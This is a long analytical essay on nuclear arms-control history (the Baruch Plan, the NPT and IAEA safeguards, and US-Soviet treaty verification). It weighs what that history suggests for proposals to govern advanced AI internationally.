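After Hiroshima, ideas like Bohr's quickly became American policy. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had taken a hard line with the Soviet Union, but he found that the bomb did not help him in negotiations. In December 1945 he adopted a plan by the science administrator Vannevar Bush, under which the United States would share information and eventually give up its bombs in stages. That month Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Byrnes then set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity company. Its scientific consultants, led by Oppenheimer, did most of the work, though he first had to teach his colleagues the physics.

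The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, finished in March 1946, started from the premise that inspection alone would not be enough. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own all the world's fissile raw materials and carry out every activity with a military use. The authority would run the mines, refineries and its own reactors, and research both weapons and peaceful uses. Countries could still have nuclear power stations and laboratories, but the authority would license and inspect them and supply their fuel.

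Such a system would have simplified inspection. Any government that ran its own enrichment plant would have been breaking the rules, whatever the plant's stated purpose, so inspectors would have had to find the plant but not guess the government's intentions.

In case the arrangement collapsed, the consultants also wanted the authority to spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could seize most of them. But they wrongly assumed that the authority could "denature" fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb.

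Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had changed the report in several ways. Private companies would do the mining and refining. Punishment for violations would be swift and certain, and might include atomic attack. Permanent members of the UN Security Council would lose their veto in atomic matters. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original report as relying on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

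Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons instead. The table compares the three plans as Zaidi and Dafoe describe them.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Private companies run them, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Plants that could make bomb material | The authority owns them | The authority owns or manages them | States keep them and promise not to make weapons |
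| Response to cheating | Mainly transparency and cooperation | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own law; the veto remains |
| What the Soviet Union does early on | Reveals its facilities in stages | Submits to a survey of its resources | Promises not to make or use atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | In the last stage | Late in the process | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

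The order of the steps mattered at least as much as the final arrangement. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and its facilities while the United States went on making bombs. If the Americans then changed their minds, they would have learned a lot about the Soviet program while losing little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its raw materials, and that the plan would make it show both before the United States decided whether to continue.

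The Gromyko Plan was flawed because it would have required the United States to destroy its entire arsenal within three months and rely on the Soviet Union to punish Soviet violators. Historians believe the Soviet government expected the United States to refuse.

### Deadlock

By the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda. Much of the public argument was about the veto, which critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought didn't matter. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could threaten war whether or not it had a veto, and no other sanction was likely to change its behavior. But Baruch had told Americans so often that removing the veto was essential that he could hardly back down.

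In December the plan received ten votes, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto. Even Oppenheimer lost hope, and by mid-1947 he was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

Some Americans and Britons wanted to impose control by force. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot called for the United States to give the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Bertrand Russell, who later wrote the manifesto of 1955, also wanted Washington to threaten war. That August the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, much earlier than most American planners had expected. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, and its arsenal grew from about a hundred atomic weapons in 1949 to more than ten thousand nuclear weapons by 1959. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.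 The IAEA was founded five years later, and Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) describes it as a much weaker body.

### Why it failed

Mistrust between the two governments grew throughout the negotiations. They were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and in February 1946 the press reported that Soviet agents had been stealing atomic secrets. But mistrust alone does not explain why an agreement was impossible, because arms control agreements are usually between governments that distrust each other.

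*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even when doing so would be best for humanity. This makes the Soviet position sound like a matter of pride, but the Soviet Union also faced a practical danger. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown the US Air Force where to bomb. Prominent Americans were calling for such an attack, so it was reasonable to keep inspectors out.

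Secrecy did the most harm on the American side. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four. Groves used secrecy rules to stifle people who disagreed with him, and he could win arguments by pointing out how little his opponents knew. His confidence rested partly on a plan to corner the world's uranium, but he didn't share the plan because it was also secret. American officials who expected to keep their monopoly for decades saw little reason to bargain it away.

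The officials drawing up war plans knew little about how many atomic bombs the United States had. One plan of January 1946 called for 196, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

Domestic politics hardened the American offer further. Truman chose Baruch, who knew little about atomic energy, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch wanted his own plan because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal. Many of the scientists who might have criticised the plan were busy fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States.

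The Soviets thought the plan would make American superiority permanent. *Pravda* asked why the United States should be allowed to keep making bombs for most of the transition. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation predicted that an international authority would in practice be American. He was probably right, given how many members of the United Nations were American allies.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that removing one or two would not have saved it. Better-informed and better-organised policymaking in Washington would probably have made no difference either. They think success would have required radically different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of equal strength. After August 1945, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he didn't want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko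 said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

If Gromyko was right, the American mistakes did not affect the outcome. But a recollection after forty years is not strong evidence, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than about the American one. No American government offered Stalin terms he could have accepted safely, so his refusal of the Baruch Plan does not prove he would have refused a better plan.

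### What the studies infer for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's most hopeful inference is that a frightening new technology can make radical proposals respectable. They attribute the respectability of such proposals in the 1940s to fear of the bomb, the recent world war, the rebuilding of international institutions and the prestige of the atomic scientists. Byrnes adopted Bush's plan in December 1945, but by the following summer the administration had already lost interest.

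They also suggest that advocates of ambitious agreements should look for officials about to leave office. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, recommended a covenant with the Soviet Union just before he retired in September 1945, when he had little to lose. The idea is clever, but they base it only on Stimson's case and a similar guess about Byrnes.

The same evidence also suggests a less hopeful reading. Baruch was at best weakly committed to international control, and Truman's commitment is unclear. Some officials backed negotiations because the public wanted them and because they expected to be able to blame Moscow when the talks failed. A government can safely propose to give up a weapon if it is confident the other side will refuse. So if a government proposes a radical plan for AI at the United Nations, that alone doesn't show that it would accept the plan if others agreed.

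Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, drew a different lesson in 2025. Hatz reports that they concluded the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A similar proposal today might be that other countries disclose all their data centres before the leading country stops training more powerful systems.

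This is good advice for anyone drafting a treaty, but the history supports it less firmly than it seems to. If Stalin would have refused any plan, an even-handed one would have failed too. Unequal agreements can also attract wide support, as the NPT did. But the Soviet Union was one of that treaty's recognised nuclear powers, so the NPT does not show that a leading country can persuade its main rival to accept a lesser position.

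All these inferences rest on a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe try to address this by studying the many decisions within the episode instead of relying on its outcome. This works quite well for claims like the one about Groves, since the records show whom he silenced and what he got wrong, but much less well for claims about what would have made Stalin agree.

### The missing Hiroshima

The people who debated the Baruch Plan had seen what an atomic bomb could do, whereas no AI system has destroyed a city. Hatz finds that several writers consider this a serious weakness in the comparison, because governments do not agree about the risks of AI as they supposedly did about nuclear risks after 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe make a similar point and add that the dangers of AI accidents are subtler and more theoretical.

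The sequence of events fits this argument. Bohr made no progress in 1944, when the danger was still theoretical, but within four months of Hiroshima his central idea had become American policy. The war had also ended and Roosevelt had died, but it's hard to believe that the bombing had no effect.

Hiroshima produced little agreement, though. The bombing persuaded people that they needed international control, but it also showed governments that the weapon worked and was worth having. Stalin reacted by speeding up his own programme. In surveys in September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90 percent thought the United States couldn't keep it for long.

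Whether an AI disaster would bring governments together may therefore depend on the kind of disaster. If one country used AI to cripple another's army, its rivals would probably want the same system. They would have much less reason to want it after an accident that mainly hurt the country that built it.

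## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the proposal for an "IAEA for AI"

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments gave up on common ownership of nuclear technology and looked for a way to share its peaceful uses without spreading nuclear weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed this in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, which led to the founding of the IAEA. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks, draw attention away from its military side and shape the new world order.

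### The bargain

The NPT has two classes of member. The first is the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and have no deadline under the treaty for giving them up. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In return they can expect help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The parties believed that the spread of nuclear weapons would seriously increase the danger of nuclear war, according to the preamble in the UN disarmament office's copy of the text, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

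Article III also bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will cover the material.

Many governments care more about getting help with civilian nuclear technology than about inspections. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear weapons at the charity Longview Philanthropy, says in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that most states are "in it for the carrots", which range from radiotherapy to power stations.

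States that have promised under the treaty not to build nuclear weapons open far more to IAEA inspectors than states that already have them. The five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only under voluntary offers, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that for 2024 the agency vouched only for material in "selected facilities" in those countries. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, let inspectors check particular items.

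### How safeguards work

A government begins by declaring its nuclear material and giving the agency the design of each plant that will handle it. The plants' operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does, and the government passes these to the agency. For any period, inspectors can calculate:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result should be zero if nobody has taken anything, but no plant can measure its material perfectly, so the agency has to decide how large a discrepancy matters. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, this is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235). The figures allow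 for losses during manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

For uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment or 125 kg at 20 percent. Below 20 percent, the significant quantity rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, or almost 1.9 tonnes of uranium in reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent. The agency can be less strict with this material because a bomb-maker would still have to enrich it.

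Accounting works well where operators handle whole fuel rods that inspectors can count, and less well where they handle powders and liquids. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent. The possible error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors could not rule out a serious theft from the books alone.

Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas. If a seal is intact, the inspector doesn't have to measure the contents again, though a seal can't prevent theft. Inspectors visit mines, enrichment plants, power stations, research reactors and waste sites, sometimes at very short notice (IAEA Bulletin, 2022). They count and weigh items, take samples and compare the results with the accounts. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) points out that nuclear materials have measurable signatures,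 so a routine inspection can detect even tiny traces of secret work.

IAEA inspectors cannot punish anyone. If they find a violation, the agency's head reports it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The board can tell the government to correct the violation and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions, but each of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto them.

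### The record

In 2024, 32 countries operated nuclear power plants but only nine had nuclear weapons, according to Scharre's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024). Five of the nine are recognised as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later left. No country has tested a nuclear weapon while belonging to the treaty as a non-nuclear state.

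Inspections only partly explain why the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that it worked because the major powers made it central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening states that did not. A country like West Germany or Japan may have gone without nuclear weapons mainly because the United States guaranteed its security.

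Afina and Lewis call the agency's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors while it secretly worked on a bomb. The inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared and had little authority to look elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency devised the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state reports more of its activities and lets inspectors visit more places.

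The accounting worked in North Korea, where inspectors found in 1992 that the plutonium the country had declared did not match their own analyses. North Korea later expelled inspectors and, as Quartz recounts, left the agency in 1994. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which the treaty allows on three months' notice. Other governments had years of warning but failed to stop it from testing a bomb in 2006.

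Something similar happened with Iran. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared the country in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing it the next day, and later that month the United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. During the bombing, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that nobody really doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is harder for inspectors to establish than how much uranium a plant has enriched.

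The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, to give other governments time to negotiate. The United States left the deal in 2018. Brundage thinks it plausible that the deal would have prevented the crisis if it had survived, but his main conclusion is that inspectors can establish facts without settling what anyone should do about them.

The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites may also make governments more reluctant to admit inspectors. Soviet leaders in the 1940s had reason to fear that inspections would show the US Air Force where to bomb, and inspectors had regularly visited both Natanz and Fordow before the attacks. But Western spies learned of Fordow before the inspectors did, so keeping inspectors out would not necessarily have protected the site.

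### What the AI proposals borrow

The best-known proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which the company's leaders called for "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than people. Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, modelled his plan in *Chips for Peace* (2024) on Eisenhower's speech. He would build it around the United States and its democratic allies, which he says contribute over 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an arrangement called "NPT+". Paul Scharre of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposes offering access to AI in exchange for safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adapts the export rule in Article III into a "Secure Chips Agreement".

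| Proposal | What it borrows | What it would restrict | What states would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | IAEA inspections | Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power | Not specified |
| O'Keefe | Atoms for Peace, the NPT and the IAEA | Dangerous systems inside member states; chips and cloud computing for non-members | Subsidised AI models, computing capacity, training or cash |
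| Emery‑Xu and colleagues | The NPT's division into two classes | The technology itself, outside a small club of major powers | Economic compensation and remote access to AI |
| Scharre | Control of uranium and plutonium | Chip sales to countries that do not regulate computing hardware | Access to capable models, and perhaps a shared international computing centre |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Article III of the NPT | Large exports of the best chips to states that fail safeguards | Chips |

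OpenAI's proposed agency would be less like the IAEA than the name suggests. The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas OpenAI's agency would inspect the leading AI developers. It could also restrict how widely they deployed a system, though the IAEA has no power to shut down a reactor. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the IAEA is a misleading example here, because major powers have never submitted to inspections as invasive as those they expect of others. They find no clear case of major powers agreeing to limit the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute.

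OpenAI proposed that companies adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, followed by individual countries, before any international agency existed. It also wanted to exempt developers below the threshold from licences and audits, an exemption that would have covered everything OpenAI sold at the time. The company said that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI, but that it did not yet know how to arrange this.

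NPT+ requires much less of the leading countries. They would agree on norms for using AI, deny the technology to other countries and compensate those countries. Tracking goods as they cross a border is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a country. The leading countries would also have less to fear from cheating, since a tenth nuclear power changes the balance of power far less than the first.

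But the leading countries could keep racing each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that racing mattered less for nuclear weapons once both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, because an extra warhead then added little and they could agree to limits. If every improvement in AI continues to bring a large advantage, the leading countries will keep taking risks, and keeping others out of the race will only reduce the number of countries taking them.

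O'Keefe tries to address this by making members regulate their own developers. An international body would set standards, members would write them into national law, and the body's experts and other members would check that they had done so. A state that did not comply could lose access to chips. He acknowledges that this may not work well for governments that build AI themselves, and that nobody yet knows whether inspectors could monitor compliance at an acceptable cost.

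### Can anyone draw a line through a general-purpose technology?

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kahn and Horowitz argue against nearly all such plans. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control an ingredient others cannot do without. They think AI has no such ingredient, since even chips are smuggled and rivals can learn to make them.

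They also object that nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important use in world politics, the bomb, and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful almost everywhere. Afina and Lewis similarly argue that developers increasingly design AI for mass use in every part of society, which makes it "the very opposite of nuclear weapons". If they are right, an inspector would learn very little from finding AI in a country, and denying a country AI would do much more economic damage than denying it enriched uranium.

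Röhrlich thinks this contrast overstates how clear the lines were in nuclear history. She writes that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, and that governments settled the thresholds through political, legal and technical negotiation. Iran is an example. The NPT sets no explicit limit on how far a state may enrich uranium, and Iran insisted that its enrichment was peaceful. Uranium also does not suddenly become explosive at 20 percent enrichment.

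She is right about the history, but the negotiators could base their limits on a stable measure. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, and a level of 20 percent will mean the same thing in ten years. The obvious equivalent for AI is the computing power used to train a system. But developers keep getting more capability out of less compute, as Lennart Heim, a specialist in computing resources, told CyberScoop. A fixed limit would therefore allow increasingly dangerous systems, and governments would have to keep renegotiating it downwards.

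Another reply is that countries have competed over a useful technology while restraining it. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that American and Soviet interests competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries while their governments signed arms control agreements. This is a fair answer to the claim that commercial rivalry rules out a treaty. It doesn't help with inspection, though, because a reactor is much easier to tell from a warhead than a helpful AI system is from a harmful one.

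The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) conclude that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI with general human-level abilities, but still suggest an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. Critics believe nobody can make that distinction.

### Value that rises by degrees

Kahn and Horowitz argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even the oldest and crudest one transforms its position. They compare AI to engines, electricity and aircraft carriers, which become more valuable as they improve. If this comparison holds, AI has no natural point at which to forbid it. They accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but call it an ambiguous and unproven idea.

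OpenAI proposed its agency specifically for superintelligence, so the two sides are partly talking about different things. The critics' description seems right for the AI systems of 2025, but it doesn't count entirely against inspections, because an AI agency could overlook some small violations without disaster. A nuclear inspector who misses 25 kg of uranium-235 may have missed a bomb, whereas a country that exceeds a limit on computing power by 10 percent gets a slightly better AI system. However, no government would start a crisis over a 10 percent excess, so small violations could accumulate.

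If there is a dangerous threshold, inspectors need to give warning before someone crosses it. In nonproliferation, the "breakout time" is the time between deciding to build a bomb and having one. Brundage thinks that for some important changes in AI it could be hours, minutes or even seconds, but that the most dangerous activities may take months. An agency could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, because each costs billions of dollars, but not the top thousand. It might also miss a company switching off a safety feature that was slowing down its research. Brundage hopes that AI auditors might eventually help with such details, but says nobody knows which risks this would work for.

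### Private firms and perfect copies

Private utilities own many of the reactors that the IAEA inspects, and they let the inspectors in because their governments have agreed to it. This weakens a common objection to an "IAEA for AI", that companies, not governments, lead in AI. O'Keefe thinks an agreement would work best if companies did most of the development, because states will find it easier to regulate their firms than their own secret programmes. But he worries that governments will be lenient with national champions.

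Copying is a much more serious problem. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so accounts like the IAEA's would still balance. An agency could keep such accounts for chips, but it would have to rely on good security at every company that held weights. Scharre, who favours controls, told CyberScoop that "all it takes is one person to leak the model".

Many developers also release their models for free. Kahn and Horowitz argue that if free models follow close behind the best ones, they may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. Controls on the most advanced systems would then not affect most consequential uses. This is a strong reason not to expect an agency to prevent ordinary misuse. It applies less to dangers that arise only in the most powerful systems, at least until free models catch up.

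### Must states agree on the danger first?

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, draws a different lesson from nuclear history, which is that states will not act together until they agree on what the threat is and that it is credible. He thought nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis, writing the same month, found no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk and complained that fear of one was distracting people from documented harms to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

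Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several prominent people in the early nuclear age doubted that the spread could be stopped, and it took more than a decade to set up the first international nuclear authority. Negotiators finished the NPT 23 years after the bombing, when five countries already had the bomb. If opinion on AI takes as long to settle, an agreement may come too late. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, raised this problem with CyberScoop, asking, "Do we have to wait? Can we not skip that step?"

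The NPT also rested on narrower interests than a shared fear for humanity. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND think the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from others. They expect no comparable deal on AI until the major powers agree on what would make AI stable. But the powers could sooner come to share an interest in keeping AI from helping terrorists make pathogens, and Brundage thinks people already agree on some dangers of this kind.

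Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have proposed alternatives. Afina and Lewis suggest releasing AI products in stages under a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, and creating an international scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Kahn and Horowitz prefer standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions rather than one agency. These ideas are more practical for AI that companies sell openly, but they offer little protection against a government that builds a dangerous system in secret. The critics would say that an inspectorate offers little protection against that either.

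### What could an AI agency offer?

Nuclear power requires a lot of capital and expertise, so a poor country that wants it needs help, but AI companies are keen to sell everywhere. Robichaud likes the idea of an agency that spreads the benefits of AI, but he told CyberScoop it wasn't clear that the market was failing to do so. If governments can already buy AI, they have little reason to accept inspections in return for it.

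The offer becomes more valuable if the best systems or chips are hard to get. Under Scharre's plan, a country that accepted controls would have easier access to very capable models for scientific research, though not for making biological weapons. The suppliers could also threaten to withdraw what a country already has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI. But if the countries that restrict chips then offer them as a reward for good behaviour, others may well think the suppliers should never have withheld them.

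O'Keefe also warns that a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. Remote access to a model would be safer for suppliers because they could cut it off, but for the same reason a government might not want its hospitals or tax offices to depend on it. He thinks recipients should take the lead in deciding which benefits they want, and notes that some people in poorer countries feel the IAEA's assistance has fallen short.

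American strategists also see shared benefits as a way to stay ahead. CNAS (2025) advised Washington to help other countries obtain useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for advanced computing power of their own. It also recommended safeguards in partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates so that neither would overtake the United States in compute. This may be sensible policy for the United States, but the Soviet Union suspected that the Baruch Plan would similarly preserve an American lead in nuclear technology.

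### Haves and have-nots

Emery-Xu and colleagues say a stratified world is probably unavoidable if only some countries may hold the most transformative AI. Most countries have accepted such a hierarchy for nuclear weapons by joining the NPT. But a country that gives up nuclear weapons can keep its nuclear power stations, and most members had little prospect of building a bomb soon anyway. Whether they would accept a similar hierarchy in AI depends on whether they can get the benefits without holding the risky parts. If ordinary economies need the same chips that train dangerous systems, restricting those chips will be difficult or impossible.

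The United States briefly tried something similar without a treaty. As Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, a rule from the last days of Joe Biden's presidency divided the world into three groups for the sale of advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights. A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes faced the harshest, and most of the world fell in between. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* records that the Trump administration withdrew it in the middle of that month, so it is unknown whether the countries in the middle group would have accepted it.

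Clubs of this kind also tend to weaken from within. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that firms in the privileged countries want to sell to the excluded ones, and that major powers overlook violations by their friends. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced their strict controls on exports to communist countries with a looser arrangement, because the threat had faded. An AI club that prevented disasters might lose support for the same reason.

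China is the hardest case because the NPT's privileged group included both superpowers. O'Keefe leaves open whether his club should admit countries that aren't democracies, but notes that China is trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the threat of losing access to American and allied chips will have much less influence on China and on any country that can buy Chinese chips.

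## Treaties between the superpowers and how they were checked

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear weapons themselves instead of asking an international agency to do it. At first they did this only from a distance, but from the late 1980s they also sent inspectors. The United States and China would probably have to check each other in much the same way under a treaty limiting advanced AI, so in some ways the US-Soviet treaties are a closer precedent than the NPT.

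### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy.

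Suppose a country has 50 suspicious tremors in a year and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who choose tremors at random have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test in three visits, and a 55 percent chance in seven. Real inspectors would start with the most suspicious tremors and do better. Seismologists could not say whether 55 percent is enough, because that depends on how much a few secret tests would help the country and how much it would suffer if caught.

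Daley therefore treats both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. Opponents of a ban also argued that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Such a cavity does muffle an explosion, but the cheater would have needed to find suitable rock and dig the cavity unnoticed. Supporters stressed these difficulties, and the science didn't settle whether to judge a ban by the possibility of cheating or by its difficulty.

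The talks failed, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty that the two governments signed later that year covered only tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors. Public alarm about fallout had added to the pressure for a ban. The partial ban dealt with most of the fallout, but both countries went on testing underground for decades.

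An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators built its ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Better seismology had removed much of the technical objection raised in 1963, but political objections remained. The treaty has still not entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

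### Counting silos from space

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first limits on the arsenals themselves, in 1972 and 1979. Neither agreement allowed inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites, radars and other sensors, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Governments accept this kind of monitoring fairly readily. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) quotes the chief American negotiator of New START, who recalled non-interference as one of the earliest and easiest points to settle.

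Reliance on satellites restricted what the negotiators could limit. An analyst can count silos and submarines in a photograph but can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so SALT I limited launchers but not warheads. It froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The Americans could accept the lower figure partly because they were ahead in bombers, which SALT I did not cover, and in fitting several warheads to one missile.

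This left a large loophole. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could triple its warheads by refitting each missile with three, without building any new launchers, and both countries expanded their arsenals in this way during the 1970s. SALT II partly closed the loophole by using missile tests, which were also visible from outside. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards a limit on multiple-warhead launchers, however many warheads its missile actually carried.

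Daley acknowledges a similar loophole in limits on computing power, since algorithms keep becoming more efficient.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missile. A total ban is easier to check than a quota, because a single banned missile anywhere proves a violation. By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors counted missiles, examined serial numbers and watched the destruction, as Hickey (2024) describes in *The GPT Dilemma*.

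The superpowers still had to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. The treaty banned only the SS-20, but the two had an identical first stage, so a stage leaving the factory could belong to either. The solution was to station foreign monitors permanently outside missile plants. Baker counts three such sites under the superpower treaties, each with 30 monitors who lived and worked nearby. The monitors did not go inside the plants. Anything big enough to be a banned missile had to leave through a few designated gates, where they measured it, weighed it or, if necessary, X-rayed it.

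START, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads, counted by a formula, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each government had to report the number, type, location and dimensions of these weapons. Baker points out that such reports are useful even if a government lies. A rival needs to know about most of a country's bases to disprove a national total, but may need only one visit if the country declares a figure for each base. The parties also agreed not to hide the data that missiles transmit during test flights, apart from 11 exceptions a year.

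New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. It ended permanent monitoring but allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the two countries carried out 328 before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Covers hid the warheads' design, but inspectors could now count how many a particular missile carried, which had not been possible in 1972.

The progress was neither steady nor permanent. Between START and New START, the United States and Russia signed a treaty in 2002 that had no inspections of its own. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) classified 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. By its count, governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The count came from a two-day research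 "sprint" and gives a minor regional agreement the same weight as START, but it suggests that intrusive inspection was largely a product of one unusual period.

### Two conventions, one with inspectors

International conventions ban both chemical and biological weapons, but only the chemical weapons convention has an inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the two conventions with the IAEA, the START treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls. For each, it examines the purpose, powers, governance and at least one suspected violation.

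The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states. It watches them destroy their chemical weapons, inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged attacks. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, governments report on themselves and consult each other if they suspect a violation. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

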